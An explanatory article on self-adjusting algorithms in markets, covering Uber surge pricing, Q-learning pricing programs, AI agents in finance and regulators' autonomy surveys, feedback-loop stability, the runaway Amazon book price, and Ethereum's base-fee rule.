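# Self-adjusting algorithms in markets and the risks of automatic control

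## What is a self-adjusting economic system?

A self-adjusting economic system measures an economic quantity, compares it with a goal, and changes a price, a trade or an interest rate without a human decision each time. Ride-hailing fares, airline ticket prices, many prices on online marketplaces and much share trading work this way. The idea comes from control engineering, where the household thermostat is the standard example, and economists, computer scientists and financial regulators now study it under various names. A single such system is usually easy to understand. Problems arise when it reacts too strongly or too late, or when many such systems share a market and react to one another as well as to buyers and sellers.

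### One price through a full cycle

On the evening of 21 March 2015, the singer Ariana Grande played a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden in New York. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, describes what happened on Uber, the ride-hailing company, when it ended. (Hall and Kendrick worked for Uber; Nosko, an economist at the University of Chicago, used the company's internal data but took no payment from it.) The number of people opening the app near the arena rose to four times its level earlier that evening. Uber's surge algorithm, which multiplies the standard fare when cars are scarce, raised prices for 35 of the next 75 minutes, most often to 1.5 times the standard fare and briefly to 1.8 times. Some people responded to the higher price by waiting or finding another way home, so requests rose much less than app openings did. The number of drivers working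 in the area rose to as much as double. Riders waited 2.6 minutes on average, the share of requests that ended in a trip did not fall, and the multiplier went back to 1.

Surge pricing is a feedback loop, in which each action changes the quantity that determines the next action. A shortage raises the price, the price changes how riders and drivers behave, and their behaviour changes the shortage. In software engineering, Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025) describes such systems more generally in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*. A managed part does the useful work, and a managing part monitors it, analyses the data, and plans and executes changes. At Uber, the managed part is the market for rides and the managing part is the surge algorithm.

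Every loop has a goal, the value that the system is designed to reach or hold. Uber publicly describes its goal as balance between riders and drivers, which is vague. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) tried to infer the goal from outside the company by running 43 simulated copies of the app in San Francisco and Manhattan for four weeks. They could not see requests, so they counted a car that vanished from the map as a probable ride. The surge multiplier tended to rise as the surplus of cars over rides shrank, and they concluded that the algorithm's goal is to keep some spare cars available.

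Gain is how strongly a system reacts to a given gap between the measured value and its goal. Uber does not publish its fare formula, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose there are 120 requests for 100 cars, a shortage of 20%, and the rule raises the fare by g times the shortage. The same shortage raises the fare by 10% if g = 0.5 and by 40% if g = 2, so the second rule has four times the gain.

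The delay is the time between a change in the market and the system's reaction to it. Chen and his co-authors found that Uber recalculated the multiplier every five minutes, separately for each area of the city, and that the multiplier tracked conditions over the preceding five minutes. A crowd that appeared just after an update could therefore face the old price for almost five minutes more. In April 2015 a software fault lengthened the delay for a few random customers, who received the previous interval's multiplier for 20 to 30 seconds. A well-built rule also allows for the time drivers need to arrive. The price formula in *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a simulation of a ride-hailing fleet, includes drivers who have committed to reach a zone before the next update. Without them, the formula would keep prices raised for a shortage that cars already on the road were about to end.

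Hall and colleagues concede in a footnote that the concert shows only a correlation, since drivers could have known when the show would end and come anyway. Their better evidence comes from New Year's Eve 2014–15, when a technical glitch switched off Uber's surge pricing across New York City for 26 minutes from 1:24 a.m., and the multiplier dropped from 2.7 to 1. Waits grew much longer and a far smaller share of requests ended in a trip. The glitch also stopped the collection of data on drivers, so nobody knows how many of them went home. The outside audit suggests that, over a five-minute window, higher prices restored balance mostly by reducing passenger demand. When one area's multiplier was at least 0.2 above its neighbours', Chen and colleagues found that demand fell a lot, while only slightly more new cars appeared there (3.7% on average). In five of the six areas they could compare,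 more cars than usual drove out.

In this loop, a higher price shrinks the gap that caused it. Other loops widen the gap, as when a falling share price triggers sales that push the price down further. Whether a loop shrinks or widens the gap depends largely on its gain and delay.

### Formulas, fixed and re-estimated

Feedback systems differ in how they turn a measurement into an action. They fall into four levels: a fixed formula, a formula whose parameters the program re-estimates from data, a learning algorithm that finds its own strategy, and an AI agent that plans from text and acts. At each higher level, a supervisor, whether a manager inside the firm or an official outside it, can know less in advance about what the system will do.

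A fixed formula always gives the same output for the same input. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Pricing*, cite a seller whose program sets its price at a fixed fraction or multiple of a rival's. Anyone who has the code can work out before launch what the program will do in any situation, but it is harder to foresee which situations will arise, since the rival may be using a formula too. A second-hand book on Amazon reached millions of dollars, probably because two sellers each set their price at a fixed multiple of the other's. Prices tied together in this way keep rising whenever the product of the two multiples is above 1, even if one seller slightly undercuts the other. Without the code, even a simple system can look erratic. When Chen's team tried to predict Uber's next multiplier from the current one, the waiting time and the balance of cars and rides, their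 models explained between 37% and 57% of the variation.

Airlines and hotels have long used the next grade of system, in which one module estimates demand from past prices and sales and another picks the most profitable price given that estimate. A textbook rule for a seller whose unit cost is 10 is price = cost × e/(e − 1), where e is the percentage of sales lost when the price goes up by 1%. If e is estimated at 2, the price is 20. If next month's estimate is 3, the price falls to 15, though the formula has not changed. A supervisor can know the form of the rule and the data it uses, test it on past years, and impose a floor and a ceiling, but cannot know next month's e in advance. Uber's surge pricing may belong roughly in this grade, since Uber says that it takes forecast market conditions into account along with current riders and drivers.

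Bank supervisors have the most practice with this grade. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), guidance that the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued with the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, covers methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. It discusses how to check that a model is conceptually sound and how to compare its output with what later happened. It excludes deterministic rules that have no such theory behind them, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for ignoring it. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a report to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority on AI in retail finance, warns that a model tested at launch may later perform differently as products, fraud and customers change.

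### Learning algorithms and Q-learning

A program that re-estimates demand learns only from what its own prices happen to reveal. A learning algorithm, which changes its strategy based on the results of its past actions, also experiments by occasionally trying a price that currently seems worse, to test whether it is. The programmer supplies no model of the market. According to Calvano's group, the programmer chooses which variables the strategy can depend on, how often the algorithm experiments, and how much weight it gives recent experience.

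Q-learning is the simple version that most of the economic research uses. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action, and each cell holds an estimate of the total payoff, now and later, of taking that action in that situation. After each step it corrects one cell:

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × (reward + d × best next value)

The learning rate a, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight new experience gets relative to old. The discount factor d, just under 1, sets how much a payoff one step later counts now. The best next value is the highest number in the row for the program's new situation.

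Suppose a seller's program charges a certain price, and the table cell for that choice holds a value of 10. The sale brings a reward of 4, the learning rate a is 0.1, the discount factor d is 0.95, and the best value in the new situation is 8. The latest experience then implies a value of 4 + 0.95 × 8 = 11.6. The program moves the cell a tenth of the way towards that value, to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 11.6 = 10.16. If exactly the same thing happens again, the cell rises to 10.304, and with enough repeats it approaches 11.6. The learning rate is a gain applied to the difference between the value in the table and the value implied by the latest sale.

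The program can't learn from its table alone whether an untried price is better, so it also needs a rule for experimenting. The most common rule is to take the action with the highest value most of the time and a random action with some small probability, such as one step in twenty. Learning this way is slow because each step updates only one cell of the table. A seller that chooses among 10 prices and remembers only its own last price and one rival's has 100 situations and 1,000 cells. Adding a second rival raises the number of cells to 10,000. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) ran their programs for hundreds of thousands of steps before their behaviour settled.

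At launch, a supervisor can inspect the reward, the list of permitted prices and the rate of experiment, but not the strategy, which does not exist yet. It has been proved that a single learner in an environment with unchanging rules ends up with the best strategy, provided that it keeps trying every action in every situation. The proof does not hold when several learners meet, because each one's environment shifts as the others learn. Calvano and colleagues say that nothing guarantees in advance that such programs will settle, or settle on a good strategy, and that one can only check afterwards. Firms can reduce the problem by training the program in a simulated market and then freezing the table, which turns it back into a fixed, though very long, formula. A program that keeps learning in the live market loses this advantage, and Mills notes that systems which change after deployment are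 harder to test and audit.

### AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) that plans and takes actions within the authority it is given. According to a paper by UK regulators, summarised in Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, agents differ from chatbots in that they break a goal into subtasks, fetch current data from outside services, carry out actions such as payments, and remember earlier interactions. Mills warns that vendors also use the label for old rule-based workflows. He says a genuine agent decides for itself how to approach a task, which tools to use and when to ask a person.

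A hotel might tell an agent to keep the rooms at least 80% full next month without selling below cost. The agent might read competitors' pages, come across news of a cancelled festival, and cut the weekend rate. Its goal is stated in a sentence, but its gain, or how sharply it changes prices in response to what it finds, isn't written down anywhere. The hotel could learn the gain only by testing the agent, and the tests would be just a sample of its behaviour, since such models may answer similar questions differently when the wording or context changes. The hotel can set limits beforehand on which accounts the agent may touch, how much it may spend, and how low it may set rates. The American bank guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", and the agencies plan to ask for comments on the subject first.

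### Where the person stands

A person can approve each of a system's actions, watch and be able to intervene, or be absent. Mills divides human involvement into five roles. In the lower three (operator, collaborator, consultant), the person still directs or decides, while the upper two, approver and observer, match approving and watching. He does not expect much of finance to become fully autonomous. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes a definition of autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without its user's involvement. By this definition, autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, so a simple formula can run unsupervised and a very capable agent can be made to wait for approval.

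Strictly, a system that waits for approval each time is not self-adjusting, but in practice the approval can become a formality. A city with 50 surge areas and prices that update every five minutes would produce 600 price decisions an hour, and whoever had to approve them would soon do so without checking. Mills expects oversight to weaken when reviewers are overloaded, short of information or too ready to trust the output. At Uber, the algorithm sets the fare and staff monitor it, capping it in an area when, for instance, a major emergency threatens public safety. Monitoring helps only if the person notices a problem in time and can stop the system. If nobody is monitoring, the only limits are those that somebody built in beforehand.

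### Some market vocabulary

The loop is more complicated in financial markets because a trading program usually measures a price that its own trades move. Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through an order book, a list of current offers to buy or sell, with their prices and quantities. Suppose the book for a share has offers to buy 100 shares at $10.00, 200 at $9.98 and 300 at $9.95, and the lowest offer to sell is $10.02. Many of these orders come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference, here two cents a share.

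Now someone sells 400 shares at once. The order uses up the 100 bid for at $10.00, the 200 at $9.98 and 100 of the 300 at $9.95, for an average of just under $9.98. The best remaining bid is $9.95. Price impact is how far an order of a given size moves the price, in this case five cents. Had there been bids for 1,000 shares at $10.00, the same sale would not have moved the price. Liquidity is how much one can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. It can disappear because market makers may cancel their orders at any moment.

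Leverage means borrowing to hold a position larger than one's own money would buy. A trader with $100 who borrows $400 can buy $500 of shares, a leverage of five. Margin is the trader's own money that the lender requires as a cushion, for example 20% of the position. If the shares fall by 10%, the position is worth $450, the debt is still $400, and the trader's own money has fallen to $50, about 11% of the position. The lender then makes a margin call, which forces the trader to pay in another $40 or sell $200 of shares, regardless of what the trader thinks they are worth.

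## Where do algorithms already set prices and trades on their own?

Programs act without human approval every day in share and futures markets, online shops, advertising auctions, electricity grids and blockchain lending. Nearly all of them follow fixed formulas or ones they re-estimate from data. Some of these uses are decades old, but AI agents are much newer. Most of the British financial firms that answered a detailed survey in 2026 had some AI agents, but hardly any let an agent act with little supervision.

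| Use | What the system measures | What it adjusts | How often | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market making in shares and futures | Order book, related prices, its own holdings | The prices at which it offers to buy and sell | Up to thousands of times a second | The firm's traders and risk staff; the exchange |
| Execution of large orders | Trading volume, price, quantity left to trade | Size and timing of small orders | Every few seconds or minutes | The trader who started the order |
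| Online retail | Rivals' prices, stock, sales | The price | From several times an hour to once a week | The seller |
| Ride-hailing | Requests and available cars | The fare | Every few minutes | Company staff |
| Advertising | Likely response to an advert, money spent so far | The bid for each advertising space | At every auction | The advertiser, through a budget and a target |
| Batteries and flexible demand | Grid frequency, electricity price, charge level | Charging and discharging | From under a second to half an hour | The owner; the grid operator |
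| Blockchain lending | Share of the deposits out on loan | The interest rate | With every deposit, loan or repayment | Holders of voting tokens |

### Trading on exchanges

A market maker's program has to earn its margin without building up a large holding. Suppose it offers to buy a share at $10.00 and to sell at $10.02, and someone sells it 5,000 shares. Its holding is now above target, so it lowers both prices by a cent. The lower prices discourage sellers and attract buyers, and the holding shrinks. The program also tracks related prices. If the future on a share index drops, it immediately lowers its quotes for the shares in that index, because faster traders would otherwise sell to it at the old price. Each revision takes microseconds to milliseconds. Nobody can approve quotes at that speed, so staff set limits in advance on holdings, losses and the number of orders, and they can switch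 the program off.

Automated trading was already normal more than ten years ago. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, studied trades from late 2012 to late 2014 and found an automated system on at least one side of nearly 80% of the volume in currency futures. Agricultural futures had the lowest share, at 38%. Many firms have since added machine-learning forecasts, but people usually still write the quoting rules and the limits on them.

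Execution algorithms split large orders into small ones to limit their effect on the price. A pension fund that sold 500,000 shares in one order would push the price down sharply, so its broker gives the job to a program. A common rule is to sell 10% of the number of shares the market traded in the previous minute. If the market trades 40,000 shares a minute, the program sells 4,000 a minute and finishes in 125 minutes. If volume doubles, it sells twice as fast. The rule does not depend on the price unless somebody adds a limit. The trader can watch the progress, change the percentage or cancel what is left.

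### Prices, bids and rates elsewhere

Online sellers can rent repricing software that checks rivals' offers and applies a rule such as "five cents below the cheapest, but never below $12". Large retailers run their own systems, which also use stock levels and recent sales. Some change prices hourly, others daily or weekly. In physical shops, the cost of printing and replacing paper labels used to discourage frequent price changes, but electronic shelf labels remove most of that cost. Sellers' main safeguards are minimum and maximum prices. A maximum would have prevented the price of one book on Amazon from reaching millions of dollars.

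Algorithms make the largest number of separate decisions in advertising. When someone opens a web page with space for an advert, an auction for that space runs in about the time the page takes to load. The advertiser gives a bidding program a budget and a target, such as $20 of advertising for each sale, and the program bids on its behalf. If the program estimates that 2% of people like this visitor will buy after clicking, it bids 2% of $20, or 40 cents a click. If each sale turns out to cost $25, it can cut its bids by a fifth, to 32 cents. Google and Meta sell advertising space and also supply the bidding program, so the advertiser depends on the seller's software to spend its money well. The advertiser can lower the budget or pause the campaign, but it mostly sees totals and averages, not individual bids.

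Some batteries respond to the frequency of the electricity grid, which is 50 hertz in Europe and falls when consumption exceeds generation. Under a British service called Dynamic Containment, a battery measures the frequency itself and, without an instruction from a control room, must reach full output within about a second once the frequency has strayed by half a hertz. Other batteries respond to prices. In eastern Australia, where the wholesale market sets a price every five minutes, software revises a battery's offers throughout the day. Some household car chargers and water heaters also wait for half-hours when electricity is cheap. Thousands of chargers responding to the same cheap half-hour could steady the grid or unsettle it, depending on how strongly they respond and after what delay.

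In blockchain lending the formula is public. On services such as Aave and Compound, depositors put cryptocurrency into a common pool and borrowers draw on it against collateral. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on the blockchain itself, sets the interest rate from the utilisation, the percentage of the pool that is out on loan. The curve usually has a kink. With invented numbers and a kink at 80%, it could be:

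- up to 80% utilisation: rate = 4% × utilisation / 80%
- above 80%: rate = 4% + 60% × (utilisation − 80%) / 20%

Borrowers then pay 2% a year when the pool is 40% lent, 4% when it is 80% lent and 34% when it is 90% lent. Each extra percentage point lent raises the rate by 0.05 percentage points until the pool is 80% lent, and by 3 points after that, which is sixty times as much. The designers chose this steep rise because depositors cannot withdraw from a fully lent pool, and a very high rate encourages borrowers to repay and new depositors to come in. Holders of the service's voting tokens must approve any change to the curve, which normally takes days. Some services also let a small group freeze a market immediately.

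### AI agents for retail investors

Small investors have had automatic trading for years. A robo-adviser uses a fixed formula to keep a customer's savings at a chosen mix, say 60% shares and 40% bonds, and trades when the mix drifts. Newer products use language models. In March 2025, Robinhood, an American broker popular with small investors, announced Cortex, an assistant that explains price moves and turns a customer's hunch into a suggested options trade, which the customer can place or ignore. The same year, Alpaca, a broker that serves software developers, published a connector that lets a language model place orders in the customer's account, with simulated or real money. The customer decides how much the model may do before it asks for approval.

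In July 2026 Mills wrote that agents would soon act for consumers. By October, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026), an official of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was saying that agents could already manage payments and investments and deal with other agents. The FCA's figures on actual use are more about people taking advice from AI than letting it act for them. Four in five less-experienced investors aged 18 to 40 had used AI to help with investing, but only 40% of consumers understood that they have no recourse if they act on such a tool's advice and it goes wrong.

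A Citi survey suggests that few investors want AI to take full control of their investments. The Standard's *Hong Kong AI adoption hits 92pc* (2026) reports that Citi questioned 1,053 people in Hong Kong who make their own investment decisions. Among those with less than HK$1.5 million under management, 77% preferred AI to inform them or recommend actions, and 4% let it manage their investments entirely on its own. Citi sells wealth management, and its respondents already owned wealth products, so the figures may not hold for people who trade through an app.

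### How much authority firms delegate

Regulators in Britain have asked firms directly how far they let agents go. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the central bank published jointly with the FCA on 26 October, is the fourth survey in a series that began in 2019. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Banks, insurers, investment firms and others sent 196 responses, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the questions on agents. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. They described what their agents may do as follows:

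| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, needing human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The shares add up to 150%, so many firms must have reported more than one level. The bottom row amounts to about two firms, but a person does not necessarily approve every action in the other 98%. Nearly half of the firms had an agent that carries out actions within predefined rules, and such an agent may act many times between human checks. The survey counts firms, so it does not show how many actions the agents took or how much money was at stake.

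Firms mostly used agents for office productivity and coding. Sixteen per cent used them to communicate with customers automatically, and 34% either did so or planned to. For executing trades, starting payments and approving outcomes for customers, no more than 9% of firms (about nine) used agents for each activity or expected to in the coming year.

These figures cover AI agents and are a poor measure of how much trading is automatic. According to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades by itself. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do run execution algorithms that place orders for clients all day without approval for each one, but the banks don't let them choose what to buy or sell.

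The survey gives a weak basis for measuring change. The share of respondents using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026, but Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that both the group of respondents and the scope of the questions changed after 2024. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) drew on 118 responses. If the firms that joined in 2026 were more likely to use AI than earlier respondents, the share would have risen even if no firm had changed its behaviour. The 2% figures for full autonomy in 2024 and 2026 are not directly comparable either, because the first is a share of AI use cases and the second is a share of firms.

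The survey was voluntary (Burges Salmon, 2026) and firms reported on themselves, so the results describe the firms that answered, not the whole sector. A small insurer also counts the same as a large bank in them. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten respondents with the most AI held 43% of all the systems reported and 62% of those that firms rated highly material.

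Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) published its own survey on 2 November 2026. The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026) reports that it covered 20 large financial firms, with 78 affiliated companies, in July and August. Of these, 30% used agentic AI in their business and 25% were piloting it, or six and five firms respectively if the percentages refer to the 20 groups. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 30% in Hong Kong and 80% in Britain. According to 证券时报's *首份AI应用调查，香港证监会划四大监管重点，AI不能替人背锅* (2026, in Chinese), the SFC counts AI as agentic if it can decide on steps towards a goal and carry them out, with access to data or tools and limited human instruction once authorised. A system that only advises might count as an agent in the British survey but not in this one. The Hong Kong firms used agents for some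 trading-related activities, but the published results do not break these down by autonomy, so they don't show whether agents placed orders or only prepared them.

In a second Hong Kong survey, 13% of financial institutions had agentic AI and 56% planned to introduce it. The Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research carried out the survey between January and July, and Zhou (2026) reports the results in *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*. The SFC found a higher figure, but it chose only large firms, so the difference fits the British evidence that AI systems are concentrated in a few big institutions.

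Other surveys report far more autonomy. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with the 2% with broad autonomy in Britain. The Cloud Security Alliance figure may count anything an agent does without a prompt as autonomy, whereas the British regulators divided autonomy into levels. Across all industries, EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) found that 21% of 1,754 senior business and government leaders said their organisations let agents initiate financial transactions, and 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions. Financial transactions can include routine invoice payments as well as share purchases. EY also sells advice on controlling AI,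 and respondents decided for themselves what counted as a material decision. The British figures are the better guide to finance because the regulators asked about specific activities and levels of authority, although the sample is small.

*AI in Capital Markets*, an exploratory study published in April 2026 by the Dutch markets supervisor, the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM), finds AI at every stage of trading, from pre-trade analysis through execution to post-trade reconciliation and reporting. AI already influences how firms process information, make decisions, and route and execute orders. Before a trade, the AFM warns, investors may treat a chatbot as a substitute for regulated advice, and firms may exaggerate how much AI their products contain. During execution, it worries that self-learning algorithms could produce harmful outcomes. After the trade, it sees a risk that opaque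 models could degrade the data supervisors rely on.

Part of the study is a thought experiment about markets ten years from now. Agents run most of the trading in both the good and the bad version, and the AFM considers neither a realistic endpoint. For the present, the AFM asks supervisors to set standards of accountability "before AI trading agents are deployed at scale", so it evidently thinks this has not happened yet. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, took a similar view that month. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the committee judged on 1 April that firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that pose systemic risk, and warned that the risk could rise rapidly as adoption grew.

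## When does automatic adjustment settle, and when does it run away?

A self-adjusting price settles if each correction leaves a smaller gap than the one before it. If the corrections are too large, the price overshoots by more each time. A delay, or a second program adjusting the same price, can make previously safe corrections too large, even if nobody has changed a formula.

### The basic result

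Take a price that a program changes once per step. Excess demand is the amount buyers want minus the amount sellers offer. It is zero at some balancing price P*, and it falls by b units for each dollar added to the price. The program raises the price by k dollars for each unit of excess demand:

- new price = old price + k × excess demand
- excess demand = −b × (old price − P*)

Call the distance between the price and P* the error. Putting the second line into the first and subtracting P* from both sides gives:

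new error = (1 − kb) × old error

Here k is the program's gain, and b is how strongly buyers and sellers respond. Only the product kb matters, so a program with low gain in a market that responds strongly can behave exactly like one with high gain in a market that responds weakly.

The error shrinks if the factor 1 − kb lies between −1 and 1, that is, if kb lies between 0 and 2. If kb is below 1, the price approaches P* from one side. If kb is between 1 and 2, the price overshoots at every step, but by less each time. Above 2, the overshoots grow. The table shows three programs that start at $22 in a market that balances at $20.

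| Step | kb = 0.5 | kb = 1.5 | kb = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $22.00 | $22.00 | $22.00 |
| 1 | $21.00 | $19.00 | $17.00 |
| 2 | $20.50 | $20.50 | $24.50 |
| 3 | $20.25 | $19.75 | $13.25 |
| 4 | $20.13 | $20.13 | $30.13 |

Someone who checked only every second step could not tell the first program from the second, though one glides and the other swings.

If kb is negative, the factor is above 1 and the price moves away from P* in one direction. This happens when a falling price reduces demand, for example because it triggers forced selling.

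### Delay

Now suppose that the program reacts to the excess demand of one step earlier. The formula becomes:

new error = error − kb × previous error

If the error is multiplied by a factor z at each step, then z² = z − kb. When kb is above 1/4, the solutions for z are complex, and the price moves in waves whose height changes by a factor of √kb per step. The waves die out only if kb is below 1, so a single step of delay halves the limit on kb, from 2 to 1.

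The case kb = 1 shows why. If the price has been $2 too high for two steps, the errors run 2, 2, 0, −2, −2, 0, 2, 2, repeating forever. At the third step the price is exactly right, but the program is still reacting to the earlier glut and cuts it by another $2. Without the delay, kb = 1 would have removed the error in one step.

Longer delays lower the limit further, to about 0.62 with two steps and 0.45 with three. The limit depends on the delay measured in steps. If a program's data are two minutes old and it acts once a minute, the delay is two steps. If it acts every 15 seconds on the same data, the delay is eight steps and the limit for each action falls to about 0.18. Running a program more often on equally old data can therefore destabilise it, unless somebody also lowers the gain. Delays of this size are common. TenneT, the Dutch electricity grid operator, updates its published figures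 on the state of the grid once a minute and describes a lag of a few minutes in them as unavoidable.

### Several controllers on one price

Suppose a designer tests a program with kb = 0.6. The factor is 0.4, so each step removes 60% of the error. If several identical programs, each built and tested separately, then act on the same price at the same moment, their corrections add up, and with n programs the factor is 1 − 0.6n. Two programs give −0.2, so the price settles faster than with one. Three give −0.8, so the price swings for a long time before it settles. Four give −1.4 and the price diverges, because together they correct 240% of the gap.

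With a one-step delay, two programs that are each stable alone become unstable together. Each has a kb of 0.6, below the limit of 1, but their combined kb is 1.2. The waves therefore grow by a factor of √1.2, or about 10%, at every step, and double roughly every eight steps.

The trouble arises because all four programs act at the same time on the same measurement. If they took turns, each measuring the market after the previous one had acted, one round would shrink the error to 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 of its size, or less than 3%. Dividing every program's gain by four would also work, but somebody would have to know how many programs there are, and the number can change daily.

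Firms that learn from experience can still overcorrect. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (2025) modeled an electricity grid with two firms, each of which could choose whether to help correct an imbalance between generation and consumption. The model included delays and limits on how fast each firm could change its output, and the firms adjusted their choices according to past payoffs. In a significant fraction of the cases, the firms learned to react so strongly that together they created an imbalance in the opposite direction.

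### The $23.7 million book

The Amazon listing mentioned earlier is a runaway loop simple enough to check by hand. Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, followed it for more than a week in April 2011. A researcher in his lab wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book by Peter Lawrence on how fruit flies develop. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that the prices of the new copies rose together every day.

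He worked out the rules from the prices. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268, a rise of almost 27%. Applying the two rules to the first price gives the following sequence.

| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
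|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| 1 | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| 2 | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

On the second day Eisen saw both copies at nearly $2.8 million, within $5,000 of each other, and later that day he saw the more expensive one at $3,536,675.57. The calculated price differs from this by less than $2. After eight more rounds, the calculation comes within $50 of the peak price of $23,698,655.93. Neither seller confirmed the rules in Eisen's account, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits so closely.

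He guessed that profnath had the book and wanted to be the cheapest seller by a small amount. He suspected that bordeebook did not have it and planned to buy a copy elsewhere if anyone ordered, which would explain the 27% margin. Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price is a good guide to what the book is worth. Neither rule took account of sales or of the used copies listed at $35.54 on the same page, so the loop had no P* to return to.

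The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. If the climb began at around $100, it lasted over seven weeks, and another month would have raised the price to about $30 billion. If the product of the two multipliers had been slightly below 1, the same rules would have slowly lowered the price towards zero.

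The runaway price probably cost nobody much, since few people would pay millions for a textbook. Eisen posted his account on 22 April 2011, according to *The Genetics of Book Price Design* (Gregory, 2011), and it became the standard example of pricing programs that raise each other's prices. Fortune (2020) retold the story after a rumour about strangely expensive cabinets on the furniture retailer Wayfair's website. It gave four explanations for odd prices online, and competing algorithms were only one of them, so an absurd price alone does not show that there is a loop.

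### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that a network of computers maintains jointly, and it also runs programs such as the lending pools described earlier. Its users' transactions go into blocks of limited size, measured in gas, a unit of computing work. Since 2021 every transaction has had to pay a base fee for each unit of gas, which a rule known as EIP-1559 adjusts after every block:

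new base fee = old base fee × (1 + 1/8 × (block size − target) / target)

The largest permitted block is twice the target, so a full block raises the fee by one eighth, an empty block lowers it by one eighth, and a block on target leaves it unchanged. Starting from 20 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of one ether, Ethereum's currency), eight full blocks raise the fee to 20 × 1.125⁸, or about 51 gwei. At the current rate of one block every 12 seconds, that takes 96 seconds.

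Before the rule came into force, Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues studied when the fee would settle (*Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, 2021). They assumed that each user has a maximum price and drops out when the fee exceeds it. Whether the fee settles depends mainly on how widely these maximum prices vary. If they vary a lot, a small rise in the fee removes a few users and the block size changes gently, but if they are nearly the same, it removes almost everyone.

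In their example, a block holds 1,000 transactions, the target is 500, and 3,000 transactions arrive before each block. The most that users will pay is spread evenly between 200 and 230, so the balancing fee is 225, which 500 users will pay. If the fee is 210 instead, 2,000 users will pay it, so the block is full and the fee rises to 236. Nobody will pay 236, so the next block is empty and the fee falls to 207, which fills the block again. The fee keeps swinging like this even though demand stays the same.

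The linear model also predicts instability. Near 225, each extra unit on the fee removes 100 transactions, so b = 100. The rule adds 225/8/500 ≈ 0.056 to the fee for each transaction above the target, so k ≈ 0.056 and kb is about 5.6, far above the limit of 2. In the linear model, the error would grow more than fourfold at every step. In practice it stays bounded, because a block cannot be more than full or less than empty, so the fee never changes by more than an eighth at a time. Leonardos and his co-authors proved that with constant demand the fee ends up within one eighth of its balancing value and stays there. The instability shows up in the blocks, which jump between full and empty.

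The fee provably converges from any starting point if the users who arrive between two blocks would exactly fill one block and their maximum prices are spread evenly over a wide enough range. For a step of one eighth, the proof requires a range of about 14% of the average maximum price, or 7% on either side. Stronger demand requires a wider range.

For any step size, the team constructed a set of maximum prices that makes the fee chaotic, so no step is safe for every group of users. Chaotic here means that the fee has cycles of every length and that some pairs of paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate. In practice nobody could predict such a fee far ahead, although the rule contains no randomness. The proof uses a theorem by Li and Yorke (1975), which shows that a one-dimensional system with a cycle of length three is chaotic. With a step of one eighth, the construction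 works when all users' maximum prices lie within about 1% of the average. That is an extreme case, but chaos also appeared with prices between 200 and 220 when enough transactions arrived to fill a block five times over.

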